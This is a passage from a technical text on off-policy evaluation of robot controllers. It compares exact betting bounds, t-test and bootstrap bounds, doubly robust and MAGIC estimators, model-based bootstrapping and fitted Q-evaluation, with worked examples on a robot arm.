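Weighted importance sampling keeps its estimates between 0 and 1 without a cap, but a bound built on it must also account for its bias. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, solved this problem for one-step decisions, in which a policy sees a situation, takes one action and receives one reward. With x = ln(2/δ), where x must be at least 2, their bound has the form

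J(π) ≥ B × (WIS − ε) − √( x / (2n) ),

with zero in place of any negative result.

The margin ε depends on how evenly the weight is spread across the logged decisions. For each decision, we redraw the action from the old policy, keep the other actions fixed, and add together the decision's shares of the total weight before and after the redraw. The sum of the squares of these numbers, averaged over the redrawn actions, limits the random error in the estimate. This sum is of order 1/n when the two policies are the same, but stays at a fixed size as n grows when they never choose the same action. The last term accounts for the random choice of situations.

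The factor B, which is at most 1, corrects the bias. In a one-step version of the earlier example with the second grip, B would be close to 0.7 on a large log. Multiplying by B would lower the weighted estimate from 0.90 to about 0.63, restoring the protection that normalizing removed.

The theorem now covers fewer cases than it originally did. Kuzborskij and colleagues found an error in their treatment of the bias, and the corrected proof assumes that every situation has exactly one right action, which earns a reward of 1, and that all others earn 0. They don't know whether the original step is true. The correction makes little numerical difference. At 10,000 decisions in one of their tests, B fell from about 0.99 to 0.98. But the assumption suits classification better than robotics, where several grips may hold a part equally well.

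The restriction to one step matters more. To compute ε and B, a program repeatedly draws new actions for the logged situations and recalculates the weights. In a sequential task, moving the arm differently at step 3 would have led to a different situation at step 4, which the log doesn't contain. Kuzborskij and colleagues leave the extension to sequential tasks open, though they think similar techniques may work for finite horizons. A cruder bound for normalized weights, based on Chebyshev's inequality, exists for sequential tasks, and Metelli and colleagues explored that approach in 2018. Kuzborskij and colleagues compared their version of it with their new bound in a one-step selection test on synthetic data. The Chebyshev bound was too loose to recommend any policy even with 20,000 decisions, while the new bound led to the best of three policies in every trial with 5,000.

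They also checked how tight the bounds were on 10,000 decisions with an effective sample size of 655. In 100 repetitions, none of the exact bounds exceeded the true value at any δ they tried, but all left a visible gap below it. An approximate method based on empirical likelihood came much closer to the true value on average, but for small δ its bounds were too high more often than δ allows.

### Betting against a candidate mean

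A more recent family of exact bounds comes from a gambling argument. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, set up a separate game for every value m that the unknown mean might have. The bettor starts each game with one unit of money and bets that m is wrong. Before seeing the next observation X, she chooses a stake λ, using only earlier observations, and the outcome multiplies her money by

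1 + λ(X − m).

If the true mean is m, this factor has expected value 1 whatever she stakes, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, her chance of ever reaching 1/δ times her starting money is then at most δ, provided she can never go into debt. Reaching that amount is therefore strong evidence against m. The confidence set consists of every m for which she has not reached it, and for δ = 0.05 the amount is 20 times her starting money. The set excludes the true mean only if she wins that much in a fair game, which has probability at most δ.

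Suppose a log contains 100 returns, all equal to 1, and the bettor tests m = 0.97 by staking all her money on each round (λ = 1/m). Each return multiplies her money by 1/0.97, so she ends with 21 units, which rules out 0.97. Against m = 0.98 she would end with about 7.5 units, so 0.98 remains possible. The lower bound is just above 0.97, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.88 for the same log and the empirical Bernstein inequality gives 0.91. A single return of 0 would have bankrupted this bettor, so in practice she stakes less.

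Hoeffding's inequality corresponds to a less favorable version of the same game. Its payoff factor is exp(λ(X − m) − λ²/8). When m is the true mean, the expected value of this factor is at most 1 and usually less, so the bettor usually loses money on average. The stake is also fixed in advance, whereas a betting interval can adjust it to the variance seen so far. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also derive a simpler closed-form interval, which is about 8 percent narrower than Maurer and Pontil's in large samples at the 95 percent level. They found in simulations that the full betting intervals were even narrower.

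Their paper assumes observations between 0 and 1, but a lower bound requires only that they be at least 0. To show that the mean is higher than m, the bettor chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1/m, and each observation X multiplies her money by 1 + λ(X − m). This multiplier is smallest when X = 0, where it equals 1 − λm, so it is never negative. A huge X only increases her money. Waudby-Smith and colleagues build on this in their 2022 paper, extending a method by Karampatziakis and co-authors. Their bounds don't require the maximum weighted return b to be known, or even finite, and they suggest smaller stakes when earlier weighted returns varied a lot.

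They prove their results for one-step decisions. The argument also applies to the weighted returns of whole episodes, because it requires only that the values are never negative and that their expected value doesn't exceed J(π). The lower bound is still loose when episodes are long. Under the earlier assumptions about the seven-joint arm, with 2,000 five-second episodes and a true success rate of 0.80, the best cap would typically give a lower bound of about 0.25 and the best fixed stake about 0.45.

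Ville's inequality also allows repeated looks at the data. It limits the probability that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 1/δ, so a team can recompute the confidence bound after every episode and stop when it likes, with a total error probability of at most δ. Most other methods don't allow this. For example, the algorithm by Jagerman and colleagues compares two empirical Bernstein bounds after every user interaction and switches policies as soon as the comparison favors the new one. Their theorem limits the probability of a bad decision to 2δ at any given moment, but not over the whole run.

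### Student's t and the bootstrap

The approximate methods estimate how much the average weighted return varies instead of allowing for the worst case. Thomas and colleagues describe two of them in their second 2015 paper.

The first is a one-sided Student's t-test. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws is close to normally distributed if their variance is finite. With s for the sample standard deviation of the weighted returns, the bound is

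X̄ − t × s / √n,

where t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, 1.73 for n = 20 and about 1.65 for large n at δ = 0.05. The variance term in the empirical Bernstein bound is equivalent to 2.72 standard errors, so that term alone requires 2.7 times as much data for the same margin, and the range term adds to this.

The second method, the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap (BCa), replaces the normal distribution with one built from the log. It has five steps.

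1. Draw n weighted returns from the log at random, with replacement, and record their average. Repeat this 2,000 times and sort the averages.
2. Find the fraction of these averages that lie below X̄, and convert it to a standard normal quantile z₀. If exactly half lie below, z₀ is 0.
3. Leave out each weighted return in turn and compute the average of the others, yᵢ. With ȳ for the mean of the yᵢ, compute a = Σ(ȳ − yᵢ)³ / ( 6 [Σ(ȳ − yᵢ)²]^(3/2) ), which is positive when the log has a long upper tail.
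4. With z for the δ quantile of the normal distribution (−1.645 for δ = 0.05), compute z_L = z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)).
5. Convert z_L back to a percentile and return the resampled average at that position.

When z₀ and a are both zero, the bound is the 5th percentile of the resampled averages. A long upper tail makes both positive, which raises the bound. For 20 draws from a moderately skewed distribution, with z₀ and a both around 0.05, BCa would use roughly the 8th percentile. The method also suits estimators that aren't simple averages, and Hanna and colleagues use bootstrapping with learned models of the environment.

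### A gamma distribution as a stand-in

Thomas and colleagues measured each method's error rate on a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, which has a mean of 100. They drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values, computed a 95 percent lower bound from each sample with each method, and repeated this 100,000 times, counting a bound as wrong if it was above 100. The capped bound was never wrong. The t-test's error rate was below 5 percent for small samples and approached 5 percent as the samples grew. BCa's error rate stayed near 5 percent at all sample sizes.

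This distribution's heavy upper tail only weakly resembles that of importance-weighted returns, though Thomas and colleagues give the resemblance as their reason for choosing it. A gamma tail is nearly exponential, so the largest of 100,000 draws is typically about 7 times the mean. In their mountain-car log, the largest of 100,000 weighted returns was about 1,650 times the mean. When the logarithm of a weight is roughly normal, the weight has a much longer tail than any gamma distribution. Skewness, a standard measure of asymmetry, is 1.4 for the test distribution and about 36,000 for the seven-joint arm's weights over 100 steps.

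Theoretical work on off-policy evaluation has moved toward weaker assumptions about the tail. For instance, *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) requires only that the weighted reward have a finite moment of order 1 + ε, for some ε between 0 and 1, so the variance can be infinite. A gamma variable has finite moments of every order, so the test is weak evidence of how BCa behaves on long robot episodes, especially since resampling can't produce a large weight that isn't in the log.

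A lower bound can still be safe when the upper tail is longer. Most logs miss the rare large weights, so their average is too low. If one enormous value M appears, it adds M/n to the average and about M/n to the standard error. The t-test subtracts at least 1.6 standard errors, so the bound goes down, often below zero. This is why Thomas and colleagues found the t-test overly conservative on skewed data. Upper bounds, however, can be too low. For the seven-joint arm, the earlier estimate of 0.40 ± 0.19 gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.72, below the true success rate of 0.80.

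A lower bound can be too high when the rare events are failures. Suppose the new controller is almost identical to the old one, so that every weight is close to 1, and its true success rate is 0.99. A log of 100 episodes has a 37 percent chance of containing no failures. Without a failure, the standard deviation is practically zero, every resampled average is practically 1, and both approximate methods give a lower bound of about 1. Their error rate is therefore at least 37 percent instead of the intended 5 percent. The gamma test could not have revealed this problem, because its distribution has no long lower tail. This case is realistic for robots, since engineers often make small changes to a controller that already works well.

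### The case for each kind of bound

Exact bounds are useful because they don't depend on the shape of the distribution of weighted returns, which an engineer can't check from a log that lacks most of the large weights. Thomas and colleagues say their capped bound "introduces no false assumptions". If the standing assumptions hold, the engineer can state the bound's error probability without a caveat about sample size.

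The argument against exact bounds is that they need more data than the user's δ requires. A method that is allowed to be wrong in 5,000 of 100,000 trials but is never wrong could meet the user's requirement with less data. In the advertising test, two million trajectories were barely enough, which a busy website can collect but a robot arm can't. If the exact bound computed from an arm's log is 0.25, the engineer learns almost nothing from it and may fall back on an estimate with no error probability. An approximate bound with an actual error rate of 8 percent would be more useful to her than that estimate.

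Waudby-Smith and colleagues regard the choice between a stronger guarantee and a tighter interval as a philosophical preference. The examples above suggest that it also depends on the data. When the risk comes from large weights on successful episodes, the t-test tends to be conservative, and the normal approximation gives up little safety. When the log contains few or no failures, the approximate bounds can fail badly, and the exact bounds give up the least tightness. With weights near 1, b is also near 1, and 100 successful episodes are enough for a betting bound of about 0.97.

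## Learned dynamics models and doubly robust estimates

Importance sampling doesn't require a model of how parts slip in a gripper, because the dynamics cancel, but each weight is a product of hundreds of ratios. The engineer can avoid that product by learning the dynamics. She uses the log to fit a transition model, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. She then runs the new controller in the model for as many simulated episodes as she likes and averages their returns to get a model-based estimate. The model can be a table of counts, a regression or a video generator that predicts camera images.

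In a tabular model, the estimated probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a is the number of times this happened in the log, divided by the number of times the old controller took action a in state s. Estimating the new controller's performance from this model involves no action ratios, so the result usually varies much less from log to log than a weighted estimate. The engineer also doesn't need the old controller's action probabilities, and the new controller can be deterministic.

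A learned dynamics model can bias the value estimate. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that there is generally no way to estimate how far a class of models is from the truth, so the size of this bias is unknown. In their view, every assumption made during evaluation makes the estimate less credible.

### Two sources of bias

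Hanna and colleagues trace the bias to two sources. The log may contain no data for some state-action pairs, so the model must extrapolate, or the model class may not include the true dynamics.

A toy version of the arm shows the difference. For each part, it chooses a firm or loose grip, then a slow or fast placement. The old controller chooses each option half the time. The new one grips firmly 80 percent of the time and, independently, places slowly 80 percent of the time.

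| Grip and placing speed | True success rate | Importance weight | Prediction of a model that ignores speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, slow | 0.9 | 2.56 | 0.8 |
| Firm, fast | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| Loose, slow | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.4 |
| Loose, fast | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

The new controller's true success rate is 0.78. Suppose first that the log has ten episodes and that the model keeps a separate entry for each combination, counting any combination without data as a failure. Each combination is missing from the log with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 percent, so the estimate averages 0.74. With 100 episodes, that probability falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹³ and the bias is negligible, because the old controller eventually tries every combination. If it never tried one of them, the model would still count that combination as a failure after a million episodes.

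If the model has no input for placing speed, it learns one success rate for each grip. Since the old controller places slowly half the time, these rates converge to 0.8 and 0.4. The model's estimate of the new controller's success rate is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. More data makes this estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 0.78.

Here the model underestimates the success rate, which is the safe direction. But for a third controller that grips the same way and places fast 80 percent of the time, the true success rate is 0.66 and the model's estimate is still 0.72. With a large log, the estimate varies little, so almost any lower bound based on its variability would be above 0.66.

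### Adding a correction with mean zero

The doubly robust estimator uses a model without relying on it to be right. Let q̂(o, a) be the model's prediction of the return from taking action a at observation o and following the new controller afterward. Averaging over the new controller's actions gives v̂(o) = Σₐ π(a|o) q̂(o, a). With w(t) for the product of the action ratios up to step t, and w(0) = 1, the estimate is

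DR = PDIS − (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ [ wᵢ(t) q̂(oₜ, aₜ) − wᵢ(t−1) v̂(oₜ) ],

where oₜ and aₜ come from episode i.

The bracket has an expected value of zero. At observation o, the old controller picks action a with probability b(a|o), so the expected value of the next ratio times the prediction is

Σₐ b(a|o) × [π(a|o) / b(a|o)] × q̂(o, a) = Σₐ π(a|o) q̂(o, a) = v̂(o).

Multiplying both sides by w(t−1) shows that the two terms in the bracket are equal on average. This holds for any q̂, however inaccurate, provided the policies overlap and q̂ doesn't depend on the episodes in the average. Since per-decision importance sampling is unbiased, the doubly robust estimate is too. The subtracted quantity is called a control variate, and it lowers the variance if it rises and falls with the importance sampling estimate.

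Rearranging the sum shows the role of the model more clearly:

DR = average of v̂(o₁) + (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ wᵢ(t) [ rₜ + γ v̂(oₜ₊₁) − q̂(oₜ, aₜ) ].

The first term is the model-based estimate. Each bracket is a one-step prediction error, and the weights multiply these errors instead of the rewards.

In the toy example, the model that ignores speed gives a first term of 0.72. The model predicts the result of the grip correctly, so the error at the first step is zero, and an episode contributes 0.72 + w(2) × (r − q̂). If the arm grips firmly, places slowly and succeeds, the contribution is 0.72 + 2.56 × 0.2 = 1.23, whereas ordinary importance sampling gives 2.56. If the same actions fail, the contribution is 0.72 − 2.56 × 0.8 = −1.33. The average contributions of the four combinations, in the order of the table, are 0.976, 0.656, 0.784 and 0.704. The old controller produces each combination equally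 often, so the expected estimate equals the true value, 0.78, even though the model is wrong.

The variance per episode falls from 0.99 to 0.21. A perfect model would reduce it only to 0.20, because whether the part lands in the slot still depends partly on chance. Jiang and Li prove that, without further assumptions about the structure of the problem, no unbiased estimator can have lower variance than the doubly robust estimator with an exact q̂. Their bound covers tasks with discrete observations and actions in which the whole history may matter.

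The word "doubly" comes from problems where the importance ratios are also unknown, so the analyst estimates both the ratios and the returns. The doubly robust estimate then converges to the correct value if either the ratios or the returns are estimated correctly. Jiang and Li are interested only in its lower variance.

### How much the correction helps on long tasks

The doubly robust estimator still uses importance weights, so how much it helps with the seven-joint arm depends on when chance events occur. Suppose, as before, that the task takes 100 steps and 80 percent of episodes succeed, and that the model's predictions are perfect given what can be known at each step. If the outcome depends on a random slip at the last step, the prediction error there has variance 0.16 and the expected squared weight is about 1,100. A standard error of 0.05 would then require about 70,000 logged episodes,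 which is no better than weighted importance sampling. If the slip happens at step 10 and the rest of the motion is predictable, the expected squared weight at that step is only 2, and about 130 episodes are enough.

Although the doubly robust estimator is unbiased, on a typical log it errs toward the prediction of a wrong model. Logs of 100 such episodes usually contain no weight above 33, and in those logs the average weight is about 0.5, so the estimate receives only about half of the correction it needs. With the slip at the last step and a model that predicts success every time, the doubly robust estimate would average 0.90 in these logs, above the true 0.80. Ordinary importance sampling errs toward zero on a typical log.

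The protection against missing actions disappears for a similar reason. For an action that the old controller never takes, v̂ includes the model's prediction, and no logged episode can correct it. In the earlier example, the new controller regrips the part in 30 percent of episodes and the old one never does. The expected estimate is 0.63 plus 0.3 times the model's predicted success rate after a second grip. If the model predicts 0.9, the expected estimate is 0.90, even if the second grip always drops the part.

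Doubly robust estimates also make exact lower bounds harder to obtain. The capped bound and the betting bound both assume that weighted returns are never negative, but a doubly robust contribution can be negative, with a magnitude about as large as the largest weight. Raising low values to a floor would increase the mean and could make the bound too high. Jiang and Li note that Hoeffding's inequality still applies, with a range that depends on the largest weight and prediction, but they use a normal approximation in their experiments.

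The engineer has to split her log because q̂ must be fitted on separate data. Jiang and Li recommend fitting q̂ on one part and averaging over the other, then swapping them and averaging the two results. If she trained the new controller on some of the episodes, she can reuse those to fit q̂, since she already can't use them for the evaluation.

Jiang and Li tested the estimator on a 100-step version of the mountain-car task, with 5,000 episodes for evaluation and four degrees of similarity between the old and new policies. With a good split of the data, it beat weighted importance sampling on the full log in all four cases. In a sailing task with random transitions, weighted importance sampling did equally well in two of four. They also used doubly robust and importance sampling estimates to choose policies, accepting a candidate only if its estimate minus a multiple of the standard error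 exceeded the old policy's performance. Doubly robust estimates led to much better policies than importance sampling did. When Jiang and Li supplied bad candidates, the doubly robust method was at least as safe with 5,000 episodes. However, the mountain car has deterministic dynamics, which is the most favorable case for the method.

### The weighted version and MAGIC

Thomas and Brunskill replace wᵢ(t)/n in the doubly robust formula with wᵢ(t) / Σⱼ wⱼ(t), so that the weights at each step add up to 1. The resulting weighted doubly robust (WDR) estimate is biased but consistent, and its variance is usually much lower than that of the unweighted estimate.

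The drift they describe, from the old policy's performance to the new one's, occurs if q̂ is zero everywhere, but not in general. In the toy example with the speed-blind model, the weighted estimate from a single episode is 0.72 + r − q̂. Its expected value under the old controller is 0.72, the model's estimate, whereas the old controller's success rate is 0.60. A model fitted to the old controller's data has prediction errors that average about zero on that data, so when the log is small, the weighted estimate stays close to the model's estimate.

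In 128 trials of each setup, WDR had the lowest mean squared error of all the estimators that use weights for the whole episode. Thomas and Brunskill then built two small problems to compare it with a model alone. In ModelFail, the model converges to the wrong dynamics, so its error stops shrinking while WDR's keeps falling. In ModelWin, the model quickly becomes accurate and has lower error than WDR. Even a perfect model leaves prediction errors when transitions are random, and large weights magnify them.

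This suggests using weights for part of the episode and the model for the rest. Thomas and Brunskill define a partial estimate g(j) that applies weighting to the first j steps and the model's prediction to everything after them. With j = 0 it is the pure model, and with j = T it is WDR. Variance tends to rise with j, while bias tends to fall. Their estimator, called MAGIC (model and guided importance sampling combining), is a weighted average Σⱼ xⱼ g(j), with nonnegative coefficients xⱼ that add up to 1. It chooses the coefficients to minimize an estimate of the mean squared error,

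(Σⱼ xⱼ Bⱼ)² + Σⱼ Σₖ xⱼ xₖ Ωⱼₖ,

where Bⱼ is the bias of g(j) and Ωⱼₖ is the covariance of g(j) and g(k).

The log gives the covariances directly, but the biases depend on the unknown J(π). Thomas and Brunskill put a confidence interval around the WDR estimate and take Bⱼ to be the distance from g(j) to that interval, or zero if g(j) lies inside it. (Their text mentions a 10 percent interval, and their formula has 0.5 as the error probability.) With few episodes, the interval is wide, most of the estimated biases are zero, and MAGIC gives more weight to the low-variance partial estimates, which are mostly those that rely on the model. As data accumulates, the interval narrows and a biased model loses its influence.

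That choice makes sense when the goal is an accurate estimate, because variance causes most of the error in small samples. It is a concern for safety, because MAGIC relies most on the model when there is the least data to test it. MAGIC also doesn't provide an error probability for its estimate.

In the tests, MAGIC usually matched or beat the better of the model and WDR. Its advantage was clearest in a problem called Hybrid, where the agent has incomplete information early in the episode and the model is accurate later. Thomas and Brunskill give the example of a robot that is initially uncertain about its surroundings. A restricted version that could mix only the pure model and pure WDR estimates did relatively poorly, so the benefit came from switching partway through the episode. Switching this way would suit the seven-joint arm, whose expected squared weight is only 4.1 after 20 steps.

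Any method that learns a Q-function can supply q̂. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared 21 hybrids, each combining one such method with the doubly robust, weighted doubly robust or MAGIC formula.

### Bootstrapping with a model

Hanna and colleagues propose two ways to bootstrap a lower bound with a learned model. Both resample whole episodes and return the 5th percentile of the resulting estimates, without the BCa corrections.

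The first method, model-based bootstrapping, fits a new transition model to each resampled log and uses the new policy's average return in that model as the estimate. The second computes the WDR estimate from each resampled log. Rebuilding the model and recomputing its value functions each time would take a lot of computation, so Hanna and colleagues fit one model to the whole log and use it for every resample.

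Resampling can't reveal an error that all the resampled models share, such as the speed-blind model's. In WDR, the importance weights correct this error as the data grows, so WDR's bootstrap bound still converges to the right value.

Hanna and colleagues also derive a limit on the model's bias. With r_max for the largest reward, P_π for the true distribution of the new policy's trajectories and P̂_π for their distribution in the model, it is

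|model's estimate − J(π)| ≤ 2 T r_max √( 2 E_b[ w log(P_π / P̂_π) ] ).

The expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model's, which measures how badly the model predicts the new policy's episodes. The weight w lets the engineer average over the old policy's episodes instead. The divergence is a sum over steps, with the model's error at each logged state and action multiplied by the weight accumulated up to that step. A model can therefore predict the log well and still evaluate the new policy badly if its errors occur mainly where the new policy would take the robot.

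Subtracting this limit from the bootstrap bound would in principle remove the risk from a biased model, but the limit is far too large to be useful. Suppose the arm's model predicts one quantity with normally distributed noise, and its predicted mean is off by 4.5 percent of a standard deviation at each step. This is an excellent model, with a divergence of about 0.001 per step and 0.1 over 100 steps. With r_max = 1, the formula still gives a limit of 89 on the bias, even though the success rate can't exceed 1.

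Part of the excess comes from the proof. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality to convert the divergence into a difference between probabilities, and the standard form of that inequality gives half the printed constant. Another factor of two can be removed because returns are never negative. The arm can earn at most 1 in an episode, so 1 can replace T r_max. These three changes reduce the limit to 0.22, which would still lower a bound from 0.80 to 0.58.

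The engineer can't compute the divergence because the true dynamics are unknown, so Hanna and colleagues substitute the model's average prediction loss. For discrete states, this loss is an upper limit on the divergence, but it includes the environment's randomness and so stays above zero even for a perfect model. For continuous states, it may not be an upper limit. Hanna and colleagues therefore use the theorem as a guide to when models are likely to fail, and don't use it to adjust the bootstrap bound.

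### Mountain Car and CliffWorld

They used both algorithms to compute 95 percent lower confidence bounds, with 2,000 resampled logs for each bound. They repeated every experiment 400 times in Mountain Car and 100 times in CliffWorld, and found the true performance by running the new policy a million times.

In Mountain Car, the old policy acted at random and the new one reached the goal in about 35 steps, out of a maximum of 100. The model was a table that assumed the car stayed where it was after any action without data. This assumption is pessimistic because every step before the goal loses a point. Both algorithms reached tight bounds with less data than bootstrapped importance sampling, and their average bounds were about the same. Without the pessimistic assumption, the purely model-based algorithm might have done better than the other. Error rates were well below 5 percent for most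 log sizes, but every method could exceed that with only two episodes.

In CliffWorld, an agent steers around cliffs by choosing horizontal and vertical accelerations. The new policy adds normally distributed noise to a hand-written controller, and the old policy adds more. The true dynamics are linear with random disturbances. Hanna and colleagues fitted one model by linear regression, which can represent these dynamics, and another that can't because it uses only a constant and the squares and cubes of the state variables.

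With the linear model, the WDR bound was tight from the start. With the wrong model, the model-based bound quickly converged to a value that was too low, and WDR gave looser bounds than per-decision weighted importance sampling with no model until the log was fairly large. This is consistent with the theory, since bad predictions can increase variance instead of reducing it.

Hanna and colleagues conclude that all methods came close enough to the permitted 5 percent error rate. With 100 repetitions, an observed rate of 5 percent has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the CliffWorld test can't distinguish 5 percent from 8 percent. More importantly, the wrong model happened to underestimate the new policy's performance. The experiment shows that a wrong model can waste data, but it doesn't test the dangerous case, in which the model overestimates performance.

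Their advice depends mainly on what the engineer knows about the model and the two policies.

| Situation | Recommended method |
|---|---|
| The model predicts held-out data well, with errors weighted toward the new policy | Model-based bootstrap |
| The new policy is deterministic, or the old policy's action probabilities are unknown | Model-based bootstrap |
| The model's quality is unknown, or the system is hard to model | WDR bootstrap |
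| The model is known to be poor | Bootstrapped importance sampling |
| The guarantee must be strict and data is plentiful | Exact bound from importance sampling |

They consider WDR's drift from the old policy's performance harmless when the only question is whether the new policy beats the old one. If the new policy is worse, the bound may be too high, but it would still be below the old policy's performance. This reasoning fails when the estimate leans toward the model instead, as in the toy example, because an optimistic model can push the estimate above the performance of both policies.

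For robots, the recommendations conflict. Robot data is often scarce, controllers are often deterministic, and human demonstrations come without action probabilities, all of which favor the pure model. But Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that robot dynamics can be complex, nonlinear, and hard to model. With deterministic controllers or human demonstrations, the engineer also lacks the action ratios needed for the weighted test of the model's quality, so she would be relying entirely on the model without a good way to check it from the log.

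Later work also combines recorded and artificial data. *PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways to compute confidence intervals for off-policy evaluation from both, and *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes a method intended to give intervals that hold for any finite number of real robot trials.

### Generating new logs from the fitted model

In *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the learned model to generate the resampled logs. Their four-step method applies to tasks with finitely many states and actions.

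1. Fit a table of transition probabilities and rewards to the log, and compute the new policy's performance from it.
2. Run the old policy inside the table to generate an artificial log with as many episodes as the real one.
3. Fit a new table to the artificial log, compute the new policy's performance from that, and record the difference from the first estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and subtract the upper and lower percentiles of the differences from the first estimate to get an interval.

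Because the method needs only a table, it can use fragments of episodes and isolated transitions, which an episode bootstrap must discard. Its intervals are approximate with a finite log. Wang and colleagues prove that the error rate approaches δ as the log grows, provided the old policy can reach every state and action that the new one would.

The first test used a two-state problem with ten steps. With 100 episodes from a different policy, the method's 95 percent intervals averaged 1.36 in width, compared with 1.53 for resampling whole episodes and 1.77 for resampling individual transitions. All three methods had error rates of 7 or 8 percent.

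The second test was a grid with a cliff, where the agent loses 50 points for a fall and 1 for any other move, and random disturbances often push it off course. The new policy was close to optimal. The 95 percent intervals, which should be wrong 5 percent of the time, performed much worse on small logs.

| Episodes | Error rate, generated logs | Average width, generated logs | Error rate, resampled episodes | Average width, resampled episodes |
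|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28% | 687 | 7% | 944 |
| 100 | 14% | 96 | 1% | 67 |
| 200 | 12% | 5.6 | 6% | 5.6 |
| 500 | 5% | 3.5 | 7% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 6% | 2.5 | 6% | 2.5 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the excess errors to severe distribution shift, where the old policy rarely visits the states that matter for the new one. They still conclude that their method consistently beats resampling episodes when logs are small and come from another policy. The first test supports this for interval width, but the cliff results don't support it for reliability. At 100 episodes, the generated logs gave intervals that were wider on average and wrong more often than those from resampling.

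Each figure comes from 100 repetitions with only 100 artificial logs per interval, so differences of a few percentage points mean little, but the gap between 28 and 7 percent is too large to explain this way. The average width of 687, on a task where the penalty for a fall is 50, also suggests that the fitted tables were sometimes very inaccurate. Even with such wide intervals, the true value fell outside them more than a quarter of the time.

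## Value functions and state-distribution ratios

The engineer needs only one number, the new controller's expected return, but a transition model must predict where every part rolls and slips. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation* that learning the whole model can be needlessly complicated when the quantity of interest may be much simpler. The engineer can instead estimate the new controller's Q-function, or the ratio of how often the new and old controllers visit each state. Both approaches work on single transitions (state, action, reward and next state), so they avoid multiplying importance weights over an episode.

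The drawback of the methods below is that they rely on the Markov assumption. They need the true state, or at least inputs that contain everything relevant to what happens next. Importance sampling does not, so it stays unbiased even when, for example, one part hides another from the camera.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

The Q-function q(s, a) is the expected future return after taking action a in state s and following the new controller π from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation

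q(s, a) = E[ r + γ q(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state and π chooses a′ there. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) turns this equation into a series of ordinary regressions.

1. Start with q₀ = 0 everywhere.
2. For each logged transition i, compute the Bellman target yᵢ = rᵢ + γ Σₐ′ π(a′|s′ᵢ) qₖ(s′ᵢ, a′). If the episode ended there, the target is just rᵢ.
3. Fit a function qₖ₊₁ that predicts yᵢ from the logged state and action.
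4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions stop changing, or T times for a task of T steps.
5. Average the final function over the initial states and the actions π would choose there.

The old controller's action probabilities appear nowhere, so a person could have steered the arm, and the new controller can be deterministic.

A simplified arm with three states, in which the part is in the bin, held, or over the slot, shows how the rounds work. Gripping works 90 percent of the time, and otherwise the part falls out of reach and the episode ends. A slow carry brings the part over the slot 80 percent of the time and drops it back into the bin otherwise, while a fast carry works half the time. Releasing the part over the slot succeeds 90 percent of the time and ends the episode either way. The old controller carries slowly half the time, and the new one always carries slowly. With γ = 1 and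 a log large enough to give these percentages exactly, FQE produces the following values for the new controller's actions.

| Round | In the bin | Held | Over the slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.720 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.720 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.850 | 0.900 |
| 5 | 0.765 | 0.850 | 0.900 |
| 7 | 0.786 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
| Limit | 0.790 | 0.878 | 0.900 |

The reward at the slot reaches the earlier states one round at a time. In round 4, for example, the value of a held part is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.648 ≈ 0.850. Every episode starts with the part in the bin, so the estimate is the value of that state, 0.790, compared with 0.769 for the old controller.

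FQE also learns from episodes that importance sampling discards. If an episode contains a single fast carry, importance sampling gives the whole episode a weight of zero, because the new controller would never carry fast. FQE still uses that episode's grips, slow carries and release.

### How regression errors add up

With a camera or continuous joint positions, the engineer has to replace the table by a linear function or a neural network, and the regression is no longer exact. Let e(s, a) be the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation for the fitted function, q(s, a) − E[r + γ q(s′, a′)]. Adding these differences along an episode cancels every intermediate value of q, which leaves

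estimate − J(π) = E_π[ e(s₁, a₁) + γ e(s₂, a₂) + γ² e(s₃, a₃) + … ].

Over 100 steps without discounting, an average error of 0.002 per step changes the estimated success rate by 0.2. With discounting, an error of at most ε at each step can add up to ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε for γ = 0.99. The total error grows in proportion to the effective length of the task, much more slowly than importance weights, which grow exponentially.

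However, the regression keeps the error e small on average over the log, while the sum runs over the states and actions that the new controller reaches. Let C be the average over the log of the squared ratio of the new controller's state-action distribution to the log's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under the new controller can be up to √C times the root-mean-square error on the log. If C is 25, a root-mean-square error of 0.002 on the log allows an average error of up to 0.01 under the new controller.

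FQE can also diverge. Suppose the regression predicts the return as θx, where x is one measured quantity and θ is the only parameter to learn. A state with x = 1 always leads to a state with x = 2, after which the episode ends. All rewards are zero, so the correct θ is 0. If the log contains only transitions out of the first state, the regression target is 2γθ, so each round multiplies θ by 2γ. With γ = 0.99, a starting value of 0.01 grows to about 9.3 in ten rounds and keeps growing.

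Transitions out of the second state limit this growth because their target is zero. If the log contains p of them for every transition out of the first state, each round of least squares multiplies θ by 2γ/(1 + 4p). The iteration converges only if p is above 0.245. Complete episodes give p = 1, but a log assembled from fragments may give a different value.

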